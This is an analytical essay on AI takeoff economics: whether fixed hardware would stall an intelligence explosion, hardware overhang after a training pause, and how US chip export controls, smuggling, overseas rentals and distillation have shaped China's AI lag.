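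The actual gain per point has been lower. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Each point added about 9 per cent to productivity if productivity rose fourfold over that time, or about 4 per cent if it doubled. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point appears to be rising.

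This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent, so a fourfold productivity gain would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

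### What would settle the question

AI developers hold the data that would help most. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Theory is unlikely to settle the matter without such data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, leaves out experiments and covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

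A direct test would be to randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get. Whitfill and Wu plan such experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could lower the cost by using AI labour, or could instead ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Doubling the labour would not be enough to find the limit, however. With α at 0.5, twice the labour raises the pace 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0, a difference too small to measure in practice. Researchers would mostly learn the relative weights of labour and compute. With 100 times the labour, the predicted gains are 3.9-fold and 10-fold, which researchers could tell apart. No company could hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run that many AI agents once they were good enough to replace researchers.

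The teams would have to keep the same chips throughout, and the company would have to test the teams' best ideas in a full-scale run. If teams with 100 times the labour found improvements about ten times as fast, and the improvements still worked at full scale, fixed hardware would probably not stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. If they progressed only about four times as fast, or their ideas worked only in small models, Epoch AI would probably be right that the explosion would soon stall until more chips were available.

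## What happens when hardware is deliberately withheld

Governments can also limit hardware deliberately by forbidding large training runs, stopping the production of AI chips, or refusing to let a rival country buy them. No government has yet ordered a general pause on AI training, so its effects are speculative. There is more evidence about export restrictions, because the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022.

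### Would progress leap when a pause ended?

If governments banned training runs above a certain size for two years, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods in small experiments. When the ban ended, a developer could train a model with far more compute than anyone had used before, and much of the missed progress might arrive within months. Hadshar and Lintz say in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a moratorium on large runs directly increases the hardware overhang.

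In 2023 Sam Altman used similar reasoning to argue for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, soon. If AGI came early, he wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*), takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang", and people would have more time to make the systems safe. He also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grows.

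Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI arrived within a few years, developers could still greatly increase their compute, so the overhang could be large. Figures for late 2026 support this objection, since a training run like the year's largest needs 0.3 per cent or less of the world's AI chips. Another reader thought Altman was imagining a world that stopped working on AGI for ten years, after which a small cluster might be enough to run it. On that reading, the danger comes from stopping research while chips improve, and a project that simply takes ten years would not create the same overhang.

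Altman's plans soon seemed to contradict the argument. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* pointed out that more chips would increase the overhang he had claimed to worry about. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. These plans and deals are a good reason to doubt that the argument guided OpenAI's decisions, but the argument could still be correct.

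### What would build up during a pause

The size of the leap depends on what keeps growing while large runs are banned:

| Source of the leap | Pause on large training runs only | Pause that also stops AI chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | Computing per dollar keeps rising, recently by 49% a year | Designs may improve, but nobody makes the chips |
| More chips | The world's stock keeps growing | The stock stays level, then shrinks as chips fail |
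| Better algorithms | Small experiments continue | Small experiments continue |
| Larger budgets | Revenue from existing models may keep growing | Money can accumulate, but it cannot buy new chips until factories restart |

The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, through both better chips and more of them. If this continued through a two-year pause that applied only to training, capacity would grow 6.8-fold. A developer using the same share of that capacity as before could then make its first training run 6.8 times as large as its last one before the pause. If small experiments also kept improving algorithms threefold a year, the new run would have about 61 times as much effective compute.

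Without the two-year pause, effective compute would grow 225-fold over the same period, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year. The first run after the pause would deliver at once the equivalent of 8 to 18 months of progress at that rate, but AI would still be less advanced than if nobody had paused. To return to the old trend immediately, the developer would also have to increase its share of the world's chips almost fourfold.

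If the pause also stopped chip production, only algorithms would improve much. They could provide a gain of up to ninefold, equivalent to about ten months of ordinary progress. A developer could still take a larger share of the existing chips when the pause ended, so stopping production would not remove the existing overhang.

These figures probably overstate what a pause would add. Companies that could not train large models would have less reason to buy chips. Small experiments also miss methods whose benefits appear only at scale. But researchers might collect several such methods during the pause without knowing their value, then get the full benefit of all of them in the first large run.

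If a government lifted its cap in stages after a pause, for example by tripling the permitted compute every few months, developers would bring the accumulated hardware into use gradually. That would turn one leap in progress into several smaller ones, although each step would still be quicker than usual.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, discusses a milder policy, in which developers limit the compute they use for research but keep deploying AI. Under such a limit, the growing stock of chips would serve customers, and companies could switch many of them to training if the limit ended. Parrack notes that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. These interruptions were too short, and affected too few companies, to show what would follow a long pause.

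### Have other technologies leapt after a pause?

AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for the same pattern and found no convincing example. A clear example would be a technology that was held back while the things it depended on kept improving, and that progressed faster than usual once the obstacle was gone, until it returned to its old trend.

Technologies often stall and then advance quickly, usually because of a new method. For example, physicists gained a few orders of magnitude in particle accelerator energy by replacing Van de Graaff generators with cyclotrons, and it took several generations of machines to get the full benefit. On a graph this can look like a pause followed by catching up, although no stored-up resource caused the rapid advance.

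Steam power fits the overhang idea somewhat better. Greek inventors built steam-driven toys about two thousand years ago, but useful engines came only after metalworking, physics and capital had improved greatly. Even then, engineers needed many decades to make steam engines efficient and common.

The search is mild evidence against a very sharp leap. Governments have rarely stopped a technology while its inputs went on improving, so there are few close historical comparisons. AI also differs from most machines because a developer can use more hardware to make a better product within months, with much the same design.

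### A model in which a pause backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to show how a pause could make takeoff faster. It measures AI capability by adding three quantities, each on a logarithmic scale:

**capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)**

An explosive takeoff begins when the combined contribution of investment, hardware and software reaches a fixed threshold. Each of the three has limited room to grow. If investment or better hardware contributes more of the total, software contributes less, so more of the possible software improvements remain unused when takeoff begins. AI systems could make those improvements quickly, whereas a new supercomputer takes over a year to build. A pause that mainly slows software research would therefore leave more software improvements available to drive the takeoff.

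The model also accounts for how many copies a developer can run after training. A hundredfold increase in investment pays for an AI system ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data. If training takes the same time as before, the larger cluster can then run ten times as many copies. The model assumes that research output grows only with the square root of the number of copies, so the tenfold increase in copies raises output about 3.2-fold.

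In one comparison, investment uses up its room to grow three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff then rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year if the effect of extra copies is included, but only from 25.5 to 28 if it is not. The post, which took 33 hours of work, stresses that these numbers are illustrative.

Almost all of the backfire therefore comes from the extra copies. The model assumes that the copies can improve software without running short of chips for experiments, but researchers disagree about whether they could. A commenter also objected to the model's fixed limit on investment. World spending on AI chips was doubling every couple of years, so the room for larger training runs was growing too, and faster spending now could use some of it up. This would support Altman's view over the model's result. The model shows that stopping one input can leave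 more of another unused, but a government cannot use its figures to judge how risky a pause would be.

### The case against racing to avoid an overhang

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for halting the development of superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online supplement includes a reply to the overhang argument, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. It gives several reasons to expect that using up the hardware early would not keep progress gradual:

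- Intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but far too fast for other animals to adapt.
- An AI that needed a large share of the world's hardware might still be clever enough to design better algorithms and chips. Data centres use as much electricity as small cities and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room for improvement.
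- If training is what takes so much hardware, the same machines become free to run many copies as soon as training ends.

The last reason is the best supported, since a cluster that has just trained a current model could run thousands of copies of it. The others are more speculative.

The reply's main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and building more AIs as early as possible does not solve that problem. This objection would hold even if racing did make progress smoother. Altman hoped that developers would learn how to make AI safe by working with increasingly capable systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they could learn fast enough. The dispute over racing is therefore mostly about how fast safety research can go and only partly about hardware.

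### How much hardware China lacks

US controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to an experiment in withholding hardware. China's largest data centres are much smaller than America's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and chip sales to estimate the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

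Horinger had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or nearer 5 per cent using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of work at the site to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. It expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts. OpenAI's Abilene site gets about 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt, so China's plentiful electricity only partly makes up for its weaker chips.

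Even so, Horinger is big enough for a serious training run. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could do about 2.8×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a little over half the compute used for Grok 4. Its chips might achieve less in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

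The gap between the US and China is similar in size. Parrack puts the US advantage in AI computing at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. Chinese factories cannot close it soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting from memory to the performance of each chip by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

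### How Chinese developers got chips anyway

The controls have always had gaps, and the rules have changed several times. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that the US would refuse licenses to export certain chips to China, and replaced it with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China at half of what US customers received.

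Lifting the controls could quickly give China much more AI computing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI chip deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting sales to China, as Parekh reports from the New York Times. The Chinese government has also been blocking imports to help domestic suppliers.

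Chinese companies also obtained chips through smugglers. After the US cracked down on smuggling around late 2025, more Chinese companies rented chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimated this remote access at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI chips, the rented chips added 15 to 20 per cent to its computing power in 2026.

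Rented chips mattered much more to some companies. Parekh cites a report by The Information that Moonshot AI rented the vast majority of its Nvidia chips, and that those chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026.

A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sold there will end up in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

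The rule's threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In 100 days, that many chips could do about an eighth of the computing used to train GPT-4. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster across connected sites. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Parekh lists leasing through intermediaries as one remaining way round the controls.

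### How much delay the shortage has caused

Chinese models are only months behind American ones. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, put the gap at three to six months in internal discussions that Parekh describes. Wang puts it at six to nine months. Both estimates probably understate the American lead, because they are based on models that people can compare, and US companies keep stronger ones unreleased.

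This lag is smaller than the difference in hardware would suggest. Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. At that disadvantage, a Chinese laboratory working independently would fall almost six months further behind each year, or nearly two years over the four years since the controls began. The comparison is rough because the compute ratio varied over that period, but Chinese developers have clearly made up much of the difference somehow.

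*Distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs, is probably one of the main ways Chinese developers keep up with American ones. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if US companies stopped distillation completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have been policing it much more aggressively since September 2026. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from watching which American methods succeed. Copying works best for a developer that is already behind, so plentiful hardware may matter more for taking the lead than for following closely.

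DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is the clearest sign of a direct delay. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* reports that using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek was still serving most of its output on Western hardware. Huawei chips have since become more useful for inference. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

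Training on Chinese chips may be improving as well. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can already support a large training run, although parameter count does not show how good the model is.

Some of the lag has other causes. US developers were already ahead when the controls began, and they have far more money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories to both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would still have bought fewer chips than American ones.

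A shortage of chips can cause a shortage of researchers. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States both for higher pay and because they can use much more compute there.

Export controls have probably delayed China's leading developers by a few months, and perhaps by as much as a year, compared with free access to American chips. No one has measured this delay directly. The low end is more likely if Chinese companies could not have afforded many more chips. The delay would have been longer without smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a complete cut-off.

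Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Anthropic competes with the companies those controls would weaken, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. The coming year will test the controls more strictly, but US companies tightened their defences against distillation only two months before the government restricted remote access. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be difficult to tell how much of the change is due to hardware.
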